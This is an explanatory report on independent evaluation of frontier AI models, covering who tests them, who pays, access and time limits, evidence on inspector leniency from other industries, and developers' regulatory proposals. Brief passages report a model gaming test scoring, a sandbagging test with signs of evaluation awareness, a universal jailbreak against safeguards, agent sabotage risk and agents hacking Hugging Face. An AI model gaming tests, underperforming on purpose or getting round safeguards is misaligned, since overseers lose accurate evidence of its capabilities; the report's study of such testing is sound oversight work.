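# Who Should Test Frontier AI, and Who Should Pay: Proposals for Qualified and Independent Evaluators

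## Who tests frontier AI models today, and who pays for it?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and a few others. They test their models for dangers themselves, and most now also let outside organisations, known as evaluators, do some of the testing. An evaluator might test whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a company's network, whether a determined user can get round the filters meant to block such help, or whether the model deceives the people it works for. The public mostly learns the results from the system card, a document the developer publishes with a new model, and sometimes from a report by the evaluator.

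Nearly all of this testing happens by private agreement. The developer usually chooses the evaluator, decides what it may see and for how long, and often pays it, an arrangement called developer-pays. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the field as of the end of 2025 and found that the two sides negotiate contracts case by case and keep them confidential, so regulators and the public rarely see the terms. It estimated that the specialised workforce was probably a few hundred people. Several of the paper's 48 authors work for evaluators, so they know the field from the inside but would also gain from the wider access the paper recommends.

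### One engagement, from contract to publication

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out long tasks with tools and little supervision. In early 2026 it ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents used inside these companies would deliberately cause harm there.

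The law firm Neal & Leroy advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements. METR was to get technical access to each company's models, along with non-public information about their capabilities, their alignment (how far a model pursues the goals its makers intend) and the controls around them. It was then to write a private report for each company and a public report covering all four. METR also offered a "silent exit option", which, judging by its name, let a company drop out without any announcement. METR explained in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it offered this option because its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, which affected how it designed the process.

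According to METR's own posts, which backlist republished as *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the four companies then let METR test internal models and read their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. To protect the secrets this access exposes, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, which *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes. At the strictest end, only the researchers directly involved know whose unreleased model they are working on, and they refer to it by a codename.

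METR organized its findings by means, motive and opportunity: what harm the agents could do, why they might try, and whether they would get the chance. Each company received its private report and could then decide which non-public evidence METR might publish. METR judged whether the missing material mattered to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledges that this judgment was subjective and that the public version leaves out some supporting detail without saying so. One week before the planned publication date, METR sent participants a draft to notify them, not to seek their approval, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The public report was published in May 2026 and is over 300 pages long.

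In its *June 2026 progress report* (2026), METR wrote that this depth of access had allowed it to bound the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR was assessing its own work for its donors, though nothing in the procedure makes the claim implausible. The pilot was unusual because it examined whole companies over a period of time, while an ordinary engagement covers one model shortly before its release.

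### Tests, reviews and audits

People speak loosely of "third-party testing" for several activities that support quite different conclusions.

A capability test measures what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance, and the result depends heavily on the set-up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test of hacking skill in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised the model's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes). Performance improved by up to 59 per cent and was still rising at the highest budget. Tests can also overstate what a model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and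 without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Finding such errors requires reviewers with enough time to go through the test records.

A safeguard test measures how well the protections around a model withstand attack. Testers from the UK institute attacked GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a universal jailbreak, a single pattern of attack that drew forbidden cyber content from the model across the malicious queries OpenAI had provided. A model can do alarmingly well on a capability test and still be reasonably safe to release if its safeguards hold, so a test report is not much use if readers can't tell whether it covers capabilities or safeguards.

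Reviewing a risk report involves more reading and arguing. A risk report is a developer's periodic account of the dangers its models pose and how it limits them, and the reviewer checks whether the evidence supports the conclusions. In *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists the faults that such reviewers find: developers treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety, select favorable data, or underestimate attackers. The forum says the method's main weakness is that documents describe safeguards as their designers intended them, which may not match how they run. In October 2025, METR published a review of an Anthropic pilot report on the risk that Anthropic's models might commit sabotage.

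Finally, an audit checks a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions. They write that auditing in this full sense does not yet exist, though they count METR's sabotage review among the first examples at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Part of the difficulty is that standards for frontier AI are only now taking shape, whereas accountants have had settled standards for generations.

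### Who the evaluators are, and where their money comes from

METR is the best-known of the non-profits, and it lives on donations. METR names among its supporters the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew and Packard foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, several pooled philanthropic funds and the UK AI Security Institute. A contract to advise the European AI Office brings in a small part of its income. It says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and in *Featured Research* it adds that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. Donations made by employees of frontier AI companies, or at their direction, are also off limits, as prospective donors learn from METR's *Why donate?*

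METR does, however, accept free use of developers' models, which it calls "significant free tokens". Companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided these tokens, and METR uses them for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. METR is open about this, and free use is hard to avoid when a model is not yet on sale. But if a developer stopped providing tokens, METR would have to pay for them or drop some of its work, which gives the developer some influence.

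Turning down fees also has drawbacks. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder explained that checking developers' increasingly complex safety arguments takes people who might otherwise work for those developers, so METR has to compete for staff using money it raises from donors. A non-profit may also have few donors. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress and builds tests of mathematical ability, lists its larger gifts in *Support us*. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave it about $22.7 million in October 2026 and $8.5 million in April 2025. Gifts that large from one funder help a non-profit stay independent of developers but make it dependent on the funder.

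Apollo Research, a firm that specialises in testing whether models scheme or deceive, by contrast generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It reasons that evaluation should develop like other well-established industries, at least until there is a better mechanism. Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out work for which the pay depends on the outcome, or which would misrepresent its findings. Outside its contracts, Apollo takes no grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in such an organisation do not take part in evaluating it.

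These rules prevent the cruder ways of buying a result, but they can do little about an evaluator's hope of winning the next contract, an old worry about inspectors in other industries. In one published case, Apollo tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5.5 would underperform on purpose when given reason to think that a high score might block its release. The model answered correctly. Apollo also read the model's reasoning and reported signs in 52 per cent of these samples that it was treating the task as a possible alignment test, against none in the comparison samples, so the correct answers may be weaker evidence of good behaviour than they seem. If OpenAI paid for this work, as Apollo's policy suggests, the fee did not stop Apollo from reporting a finding that weakened the good result. However, this is a single case, and OpenAI itself chose to publicise it.

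Less is public about the commercial testers. Irregular works on cyber security, while Gray Swan and Haize Labs focus on breaking safeguards. Conventional security auditors also certify some developers' ordinary computer security, under schemes that many other industries use. Brundage and colleagues say that AI assessment in general is funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from developers, and developers are the natural source of income for a business that sells testing. Some of this work is closer to consultancy than to outside scrutiny. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "supplementation" for work in which outside experts design tests for a developer's internal use or provide extra help in busy periods. System cards do not always name the testers, and Google DeepMind in particular often mentions outside testing without saying who did it.

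Governments run the remaining group of testers. The two most important are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Brundage and colleagues, the UK institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and CAISI has substantially less. Because both are publicly funded, neither needs a fee from the companies it tests. OpenAI and Anthropic have also given both of them access that few others get, including several versions of the classifiers that screen the companies' models' inputs and outputs, along with details of how the safeguards work and what their known weaknesses are. Still, like all other testers, the institutes can test only with the developers' permission.

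### What a developer controls besides the fee

Even a developer that paid its evaluators nothing would decide whom to invite, when to invite them, and how much access to give them. The Frontier Model Forum says its members bring in assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", so the company whose model is being tested also decides what counts as meaningful.

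The developer can also influence how its models are tested. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent, and gives them guidance on how to get the best performance. This is sensible because a model in a poor set-up will look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is. OpenAI also supplied the malicious queries for the GPT-5.5 safeguard test. None of this suggests bad faith.

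Evaluators also face practical obstacles during testing. Brundage and colleagues report very low limits on how fast evaluators may query a model, mid-test updates that make earlier results worthless, and overloaded servers that switch to a weaker version of the model without warning. Most of these problems probably result from haste rather than intent, but outsiders have little means of telling. Developers also often decline to guarantee that they will not train on an evaluator's questions, and doing so would spoil the next evaluation.

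Companies also have some control over publication, because contracts commonly restrict what an evaluator may disclose. METR's pilot was less restrictive. The companies could withhold evidence but had no right to approve the text. An evaluator that wants access to the next model must also stay on decent terms with the company that owns it, and Brundage and colleagues think this may quietly push evaluators to soften or omit findings. They offer no measured case, and one would be hard to document. The best evidence is perhaps METR's remark about the silent exit option. METR takes no fee, but the need for good relations still shaped its procedure, so a reform that dealt only with money would not remove this pressure.

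*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out developers' reasons for keeping control. An evaluator with deep access can work out trade secrets such as a model's size and architecture, and leaked details of how to bypass a safeguard would help criminals. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Supervising visitors takes staff time, and long tests can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues think developers can deal with most of these problems through ordinary precautions such as confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire, and interfaces that let an evaluator study a model without holding a copy of it. That seems right for moderate levels of access but is less obvious for the deepest, which they treat as experimental.

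### How much access, and how much time

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets evaluators question the model and read its answers, sometimes with its chain of thought. Grey-box access also lets them see some of the model's workings, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word, and train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets them examine and alter all of the model's internal states. Evaluators mostly get black-box access. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model, one whose inner workings its developer keeps private.

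The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, and according to a footnote, Apollo Research and the UK government's institute had "less than a week" with Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues found no company that appeared to have allowed more than 20 days. They propose three standard levels of access, and even the lowest includes 20 business days.

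Evaluators can run existing tests in a week. With three weeks or less, they usually lack the time to design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat those that failed, and they tend to find only the obvious weaknesses. A short test that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence of safety. Longer testing causes delay, and a model may change so much in 20 business days that customers get a different version from the one tested.

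Charnock and colleagues worked from public documents, so they may have missed better arrangements that nobody announced. Access has also expanded. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that evaluators rarely if ever see a model's chain of thought, but OpenAI says that METR and Apollo have used such access in its evaluations since GPT-5, and METR's pilot extended it to four companies. METR also now lists new kinds of work, including an investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an assessment at Anthropic of how much AI is speeding up AI research. In each case, the company being examined still had to grant access.

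Developers and policy researchers have proposed four main remedies. Qualification would require evaluators to meet a standard of competence, security and independence before anyone relied on their findings. Conflict-of-interest rules would require evaluators to disclose financial, employment and personal ties that could bias their judgement. Pooled funding would pay evaluators from a shared fund with several sources of money, so that no developer pays its own evaluator. Safeguards against evaluator shopping would make it harder for developers to seek out the evaluator that will demand the least and judge most leniently.

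## Do inspectors go easy on clients who choose and pay them?

All four remedies are based at least partly on the assumption that evaluators who depend on a developer for income or for their next job will judge it more leniently than evaluators who don't. There is little direct evidence of this in AI, because outsiders can rarely repeat an evaluator's work to check it. But companies in other industries have hired their own inspectors for decades, and in a few of those industries economists have checked the inspectors' findings. The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

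### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Factories in Gujarat that could pollute heavily must submit an environmental audit every year. The state's High Court created the scheme in 1996 because government inspections did not seem to be enforcing pollution limits. Each plant hires and pays a private auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in wastewater and boiler smoke, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator.

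The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes rules that required audit teams to meet technical standards and renew their certification every two years. No team could audit more than 15 plants a year, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification. On paper, Gujarat had qualified auditors, a form of rotation and a penalty for dishonesty, but each plant still chose and paid its own auditor.

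Plants, auditors and the regulator all told the researchers the resulting reports were unreliable. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, roughly $200 to $300. Plants that hired their own auditors paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, would have cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

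To check the auditors' reports, the researchers sent teams from engineering colleges on repeat visits, called backchecks, to measure the same pollutants at the same points in the plants. Auditors had reported 93 per cent of plants as within the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but 59 per cent of the backcheck readings were above it. The auditors' figures bunched just under the limit, where they were presumably less likely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

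### What the researchers changed

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran a different system in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 plants in the industrial regions around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to submit this type of audit. A lottery assigned about half of them to the new system, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors.

Plants under the new system had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central pool paid that auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit. The researchers raised this money for the study, so the experiment did not test whether plants would pay into such a pool themselves, as companies in some industries do through levies. The college teams rechecked a random fifth of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit visit. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck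 but got no warning before one.

In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. For each pollutant, they took the gap between the auditor's reading and the backcheck, scaled it by how much readings of that pollutant normally vary, and averaged the results into one score per auditor. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

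Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The rate fell from 29 per cent of readings to around 5 per cent. Some false reporting continued, as the figures for particulates show.

| Share of particulate readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| Plants that hired their own auditor | 73% | 19% |
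| Plants under the new system | 39% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. They reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so better auditors joining the experiment can't explain the improvement. These firms were certified under both systems, which suggests that qualification alone doesn't ensure honest reports.

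Plants under the new system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary around their average). Part of that estimate depends on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest readings, the reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, although they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

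Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Accurate reports probably had this uneven effect because the regulator was much more likely to act on very high readings. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant's reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where the reading was under one and a half times the limit.

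### Why no single part of the package gets the credit

The researchers introduced random assignment, the flat fee and the backchecks together, because 473 plants were too few to test each part separately. They also doubted that some of the parts would achieve much alone. If plants still chose their auditors, they could look for a lenient one even if a central pool paid a fixed fee. Backchecks would be a weak deterrent if a reputation for leniency still brought auditors business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements. An auditor who earned more but faced no checks could keep the extra money or hand part of it back to the plant. For this last point, the researchers cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when there was a reasonable chance of an audit.

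Paying for accuracy may have made a difference. When the bonus began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. However, the lottery did not decide when the bonus began, so anything else that changed for those plants then could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that backchecks had an effect of their own. In the final season, the researchers backchecked some plants that had hired their own auditors, and audit firms that had just been through one of these checks seem to have reported more accurately at such plants afterwards.

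Gujarat's package of changes included pooled funding and worked, so people who want pooled funding for AI testing can fairly cite it. But it isn't evidence for a fund that pays whichever evaluator the developer picks, because nobody tried that there. The researchers' reasoning suggests that such a fund would disappoint.

The researchers put the cost of the whole package at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, though they stress that both figures are tentative. The study covered only two years, and they note that over a longer period the backcheckers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

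### Bond ratings: the payer and the competition

Gujarat's auditors often seem to have skipped the work altogether, so AI evaluators may reasonably object to being compared with them. Credit rating agencies are more like AI evaluators in some ways, since they sell a judgement about the future and depend on their reputation. Agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for the grades, but now the borrower, known as the issuer, usually does.

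Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in borrowers' finances can't explain why S&P caught up, because it would have lifted both agencies' ratings.

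S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fee caused the increase. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which saved the issuer roughly a tenth of a percentage point in interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974. This distortion was far subtler than the one in Gujarat. If AI evaluators are biased, they seem more likely to be slightly but consistently generous in this way than to fabricate results.

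A higher rating is not necessarily less accurate, and S&P may have been too strict before 1974. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, defends issuer-paid ratings in *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020). It argues that they give a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and points out that better-rated securities defaulted less often even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. This suggests that paid ratings aren't worthless, but it doesn't rule out general inflation, because better-rated securities would still default less often if every rating were a notch too high.

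Changing who pays may also replace one bias with another. Fazeli's draft paper *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2020) found that Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulations make some investors hold more capital against poorly rated bonds, so those investors also profit from a generous rating. Contributors to a pooled fund for AI testing, such as a philanthropist worried about AI risk or a government keen on its national industry, might likewise prefer certain results.

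Competition between rating agencies can also make ratings more lenient. Moody's and S&P dominated the market until the 1990s. Fitch, a third agency, then grew from issuing fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in the typical industry in 1997 to about a third by 2007. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where Fitch grew much faster with those where it grew more slowly. Where Fitch gained more market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. In one version of the analysis, companies that S&P rated speculative grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

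Becker and Milbourn think this happened because competition made a good reputation less valuable. An agency that refuses to flatter a client gives up money today because it expects its reputation to bring in profits later. If a competitor is going to take part of those profits anyway, the agency has less reason to be honest. The more obvious explanation, that issuers took their business to the most lenient agency, does not fit this market well. Moody's and S&P rate nearly all American corporate bonds whether or not the issuer pays, so an issuer can't make a bad rating disappear.

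They could not assign Fitch's market share at random, so some hidden difference between industries might explain the result. They tested several possible explanations, including growth in borrowing and the general difficulty of predicting defaults, and none accounted for it. They also mention evidence that competition can help. In insurance, the arrival of a second rating agency seems to have made ratings more informative. Competition has also had good effects among stock analysts, who earn their money indirectly from investors and find out fairly soon whether their forecasts were right.

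### Garages that could not compete on price

A study of car inspections in New York State comes closest to testing what happens when an inspector's fee is fixed but customers can still choose their inspector. The state licenses private garages to check that cars' emissions systems work, and it sets the price, which at the time was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, but they can still win customers by passing their cars, and a loyal customer's repair work is worth far more than the test fee. Owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

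Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analysed 28 million car tests at 11,423 testing stations between 2007 and 2010. After adjusting for the cars' age, model and mileage, they found that the pass rate rose by a little under 0.1 percentage points with each additional competitor within 0.2 miles. Only about 7 per cent of cars failed, so with each additional competitor, stations passed roughly one more in every hundred cars that should have failed. The effect grew with every competitor up to the sixth, although each one added less than the one before.

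The researchers inferred leniency from pass rates without observing any cheating, so they needed to rule out other reasons why garages in busy areas might pass more cars. One comparison used stations that cities, universities and utilities run for their own vehicles. These stations have no outside customers to lose, and nearby competitors did not make them more lenient. Competition increased leniency more at new garages, which had yet to build a clientele, than at established ones.

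In 2010 New York State officials made nearly 7,000 open and undercover visits to garages, and the state revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. As in Gujarat, certification and the threat of losing it did not solve the problem while customers could still choose their inspectors. This matters for pooled funding, because a standard fee removes one reason to please the client but leaves the prospect of repeat business.

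### When reputation holds, and when it fails

Inspectors sometimes resist their clients. Becker and Milbourn cite a study by Covitz and Harrison of ratings between 1997 and 2002, which found that concern for reputation outweighed the conflict of interest at Moody's and S&P. The two findings are compatible because Fitch was only starting to grow in those years. Concern for reputation may have restrained the two dominant agencies reasonably well at first, then restrained them less as competition increased.

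Some of Gujarat's auditors were honest even under the old system. A companion paper, *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), compared 17 audit firms that plants had hired themselves. Fifteen reported less pollution than the backchecks found, but only seven of them had a gap too large to put down to chance. The worst under-reported by one and a half standard deviations, while the best showed no bias. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12 per cent more than one at the 25th, and its clients received 22 per cent fewer costly penalties.

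The researchers suggest that cleaner plants paid extra for accurate auditors to show the regulator that they had nothing to hide, which worked because the regulator knew which auditors were good. With only 17 firms, the evidence is thin, and the difference in pay could be due to chance. Still, a frontier developer might have a similar motive. If it believes its models are safe and wants to convince governments and customers, it gains more from a demanding evaluator than from an easy one. A developer with doubts about its models has the opposite incentive, even though it most needs a demanding evaluator.

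Arthur Andersen, once one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, is the most famous case of reputation failing to keep an auditor strict. Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts in partnerships outside its published accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other services. Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as an investigation approached, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost nearly all of its business.

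Enron alone can't establish that fees corrupt auditors, though it is often the first example people give. Every large auditor took fees from the companies it audited, and most of those companies did not collapse. Enron is better evidence of the limits of deterrence. Its auditor, Andersen, had a valuable reputation and faced ruinous penalties, but approved the accounts anyway. One common explanation is that the partners who handled a large client had their own careers tied to keeping it, while the whole firm shared the risk to its reputation. Andersen was punished severely, but only after investors had lost their money.

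Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act put the auditors of public companies under a new oversight body that could investigate and fine them, and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission had asked for mandatory rotation of auditors, but Congress did not adopt it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors. When Duflo and colleagues published their experiment in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform, in any industry, that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

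### How much carries over to frontier AI

These studies make it hard to believe that AI evaluators would be immune to this bias. They cover different countries and kinds of work, and in each case inspectors were more lenient when they had more to gain from pleasing the client. The inspectors may not have realized they were doing it. Some psychologists have argued that an auditor closely involved with a client's interests can't stay impartial even when trying to. The studies are a less reliable guide to how large the bias would be among AI evaluators, or to which remedy would reduce it.

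Much of the difficulty lies in measurement. A second team can go back to a chimney a few days later and take the same reading with the same equipment. Another evaluator can similarly repeat some AI tests, such as capability tests or attacks on the safeguards, if the developer keeps the exact version of the model available. But two honest testers may get very different results. METR's first estimate of the length of task that GPT-5.4 could handle was about twice the figure it reached after reviewers examined the records. A gap between an evaluator's result and a repeat test might therefore result from haste, a different set-up or bad luck, and a scheme that docked pay for every gap would punish a good deal of honest work.

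A judgement about catastrophic risk can't be checked by repeating a measurement. A reviewer who concludes that a model is unlikely to help someone build a biological weapon, or to sabotage the company that runs it, is estimating the chance of an event that has no track record. If no disaster follows, the reviewer may have been right or just lucky. Bond ratings have a milder form of this problem. A bond may not mature for ten or twenty years, but agencies rate tens of thousands of securities, so their errors eventually show up in the averages. Frontier AI has a few dozen models at most and, hopefully, no catastrophes to learn from. Paying for accuracy, the part of the Gujarat package with the best separate evidence behind it, could therefore apply to repeatable tests but not to the overall verdict. A second reviewer could still check whether the first had read the evidence carefully and whether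 the conclusion followed from it.

Gujarat also had hundreds of similar plants and about 40 audit firms each year, any of which could do the job, whereas AI has a handful of developers and a small group of specialist evaluators. An evaluator that is good at detecting deception may know little about biology. Drawing lots among two or three suitable organisations would not remove much of the developer's influence, since each would expect to deal with the same developer again soon. Researchers also could not learn much from a trial with five or six companies. Duflo and colleagues add that where an auditor needs a long time to learn how a client works, assignments of more than a year may be better than frequent changes. This probably applies to AI developers, whose systems and safeguards take months to understand.

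If Becker and Milbourn are right about ratings, a few evaluators with valuable reputations could be more reliable than many new firms competing for contracts. The evidence from New York garages suggests the same. The present evaluators can't do all the work, so many proposals for AI testing aim to add more. But if developers still choose their evaluators, adding more could make leniency worse.

Money also mattered more in Gujarat than it does in AI. Auditors there needed the plants' fees, but once the researchers had assigned them to a plant, they could do their work without its goodwill. METR takes no fees from developers but still has to persuade them to open their systems. Plants in Gujarat that failed to submit an audit risked closure and the loss of their water and electricity, while most frontier developers admit evaluators voluntarily and could decline a test if they disliked the evaluator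 assigned to them. Even with the penalties in Gujarat, about three in ten of the plants in the experiment filed no audit in a given year, and the researchers suspect that especially dirty plants were among them.

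## What have AI developers and policy researchers proposed?

In June 2026, the frontier developers Anthropic and OpenAI asked the US government to require the largest AI companies to undergo outside review. Brundage and colleagues had published a plan that January with stricter rules on independence and a body to oversee the auditors. Since September, Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun bringing evaluators into their offices under private agreements.

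### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's (2026) Advanced AI Framework applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The financial condition exempts universities and start-ups, but it would also exempt a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model. Anthropic concedes that a threshold based on capabilities may make more sense if training costs fall.

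These developers would test their models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to begin regularly engaging at least one qualified independent evaluator to make its own assessment of those dangers.

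The evaluator would get the unredacted risk report and system cards, access to the developer's most capable models, and reasonable answers to its questions. It would then publish a review of the risk report, covering whether the report gives enough information, whether its reasoning is rigorous, whether the public version leaves out anything important, and whether the evaluator disagrees about the level of risk. The evaluator would have to protect confidential material such as trade secrets and a model's architecture, but could otherwise generally publish what it liked, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review.

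METR already does something close to this for Anthropic. METR (2026) reviewed the section on AI systems that automate research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published both its original review and an updated one that anticipated changes to the public report, each with an appendix explaining how the two versions differed. Readers can therefore see where METR's opinion changed.

Anthropic thinks there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, but it offers lawmakers a menu of options and does not settle on one. In the main option, a government agency would read the published reports and look for four kinds of violation:

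- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not qualified or disinterested enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer or the evaluator found that the models pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent overreach, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for these remedies and forbid it from acting on its own assessment of the risk.

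That last restriction would make the evaluator very powerful. If both the developer and a lenient evaluator said a model was safe, the agency could not act on its own belief that the model was dangerous. It would have to show that the evaluator was unfit or had too little time or access. The rules for choosing evaluators would then matter about as much as the power to block a release, and Anthropic leaves most of those rules open. The time requirement could be demanding, since a strict agency might well reject tests as short as those Charnock and colleagues described.

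### OpenAI's blueprint

In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company proposes an annual audit, periodic technical assessments and a government test before release.

For the audit, each large developer would hire an independent third party to check whether it complies with safety requirements, including its own published safety framework. This task is narrower than the one Anthropic proposes, in which the evaluator would have to say publicly whether it agreed with the company about the risk. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its procedures exactly and still think its models too dangerous to release.

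The technical assessments would examine the models, and the company's use of them, in more depth. Developers above a set capability level would undergo them periodically, and only organisations certified by CAISI, the US government's testing body, could carry them out. OpenAI wants assessors to look first at recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and at the models that developers use internally. The assessors would report to CAISI, but the proposal doesn't say they would have to publish their findings.

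CAISI itself would evaluate the most capable models before their public release, once it had the staff and expertise. It could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would have to disclose the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

An evaluation may influence a release even if it can't stop it. A company that ignored a published government warning would struggle to justify its decision to customers or a court if something went wrong. OpenAI would also bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that had not been through a recognised safety evaluation, which could lose their developers a lot of business. The deadline is more worrying, because a short-staffed agency might often miss it, and CAISI has far less money than its British counterpart. OpenAI wants Congress to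 fund CAISI properly and give it new duties only as it becomes able to perform them.

The two companies also disagree about state laws. OpenAI wants the federal framework to override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. Anthropic would allow this only if the federal regime matched or exceeded the strongest measures in Anthropic's own framework, and only for the functions that Congress had taken over.

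### Four levels of assurance and an "auditor of auditors"

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much it proves. The levels describe how much the auditor had to rely on the company's own claims.

At AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly comment on a particular system. Brundage and colleagues describe this as the peak of current practice and recommend it as the baseline for frontier AI generally, by which they mean systems no more than a year behind the best. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers the risks of the company as a whole. They want the leading developers to reach this level soon. At AAL-3, the auditor takes still less on trust, and at AAL-4 it can rule out that the company has deceived it about anything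 important. Nobody can yet perform an audit at either of these levels, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and pilots to make them possible.

The levels would make it harder to pass off a quick test as a thorough audit. However, they measure confidence in the audit's conclusion, so an audit that found a company dangerous could still have a high level. A developer might advertise a high level as a safety rating, so the level would need to appear with the audit's conclusion.

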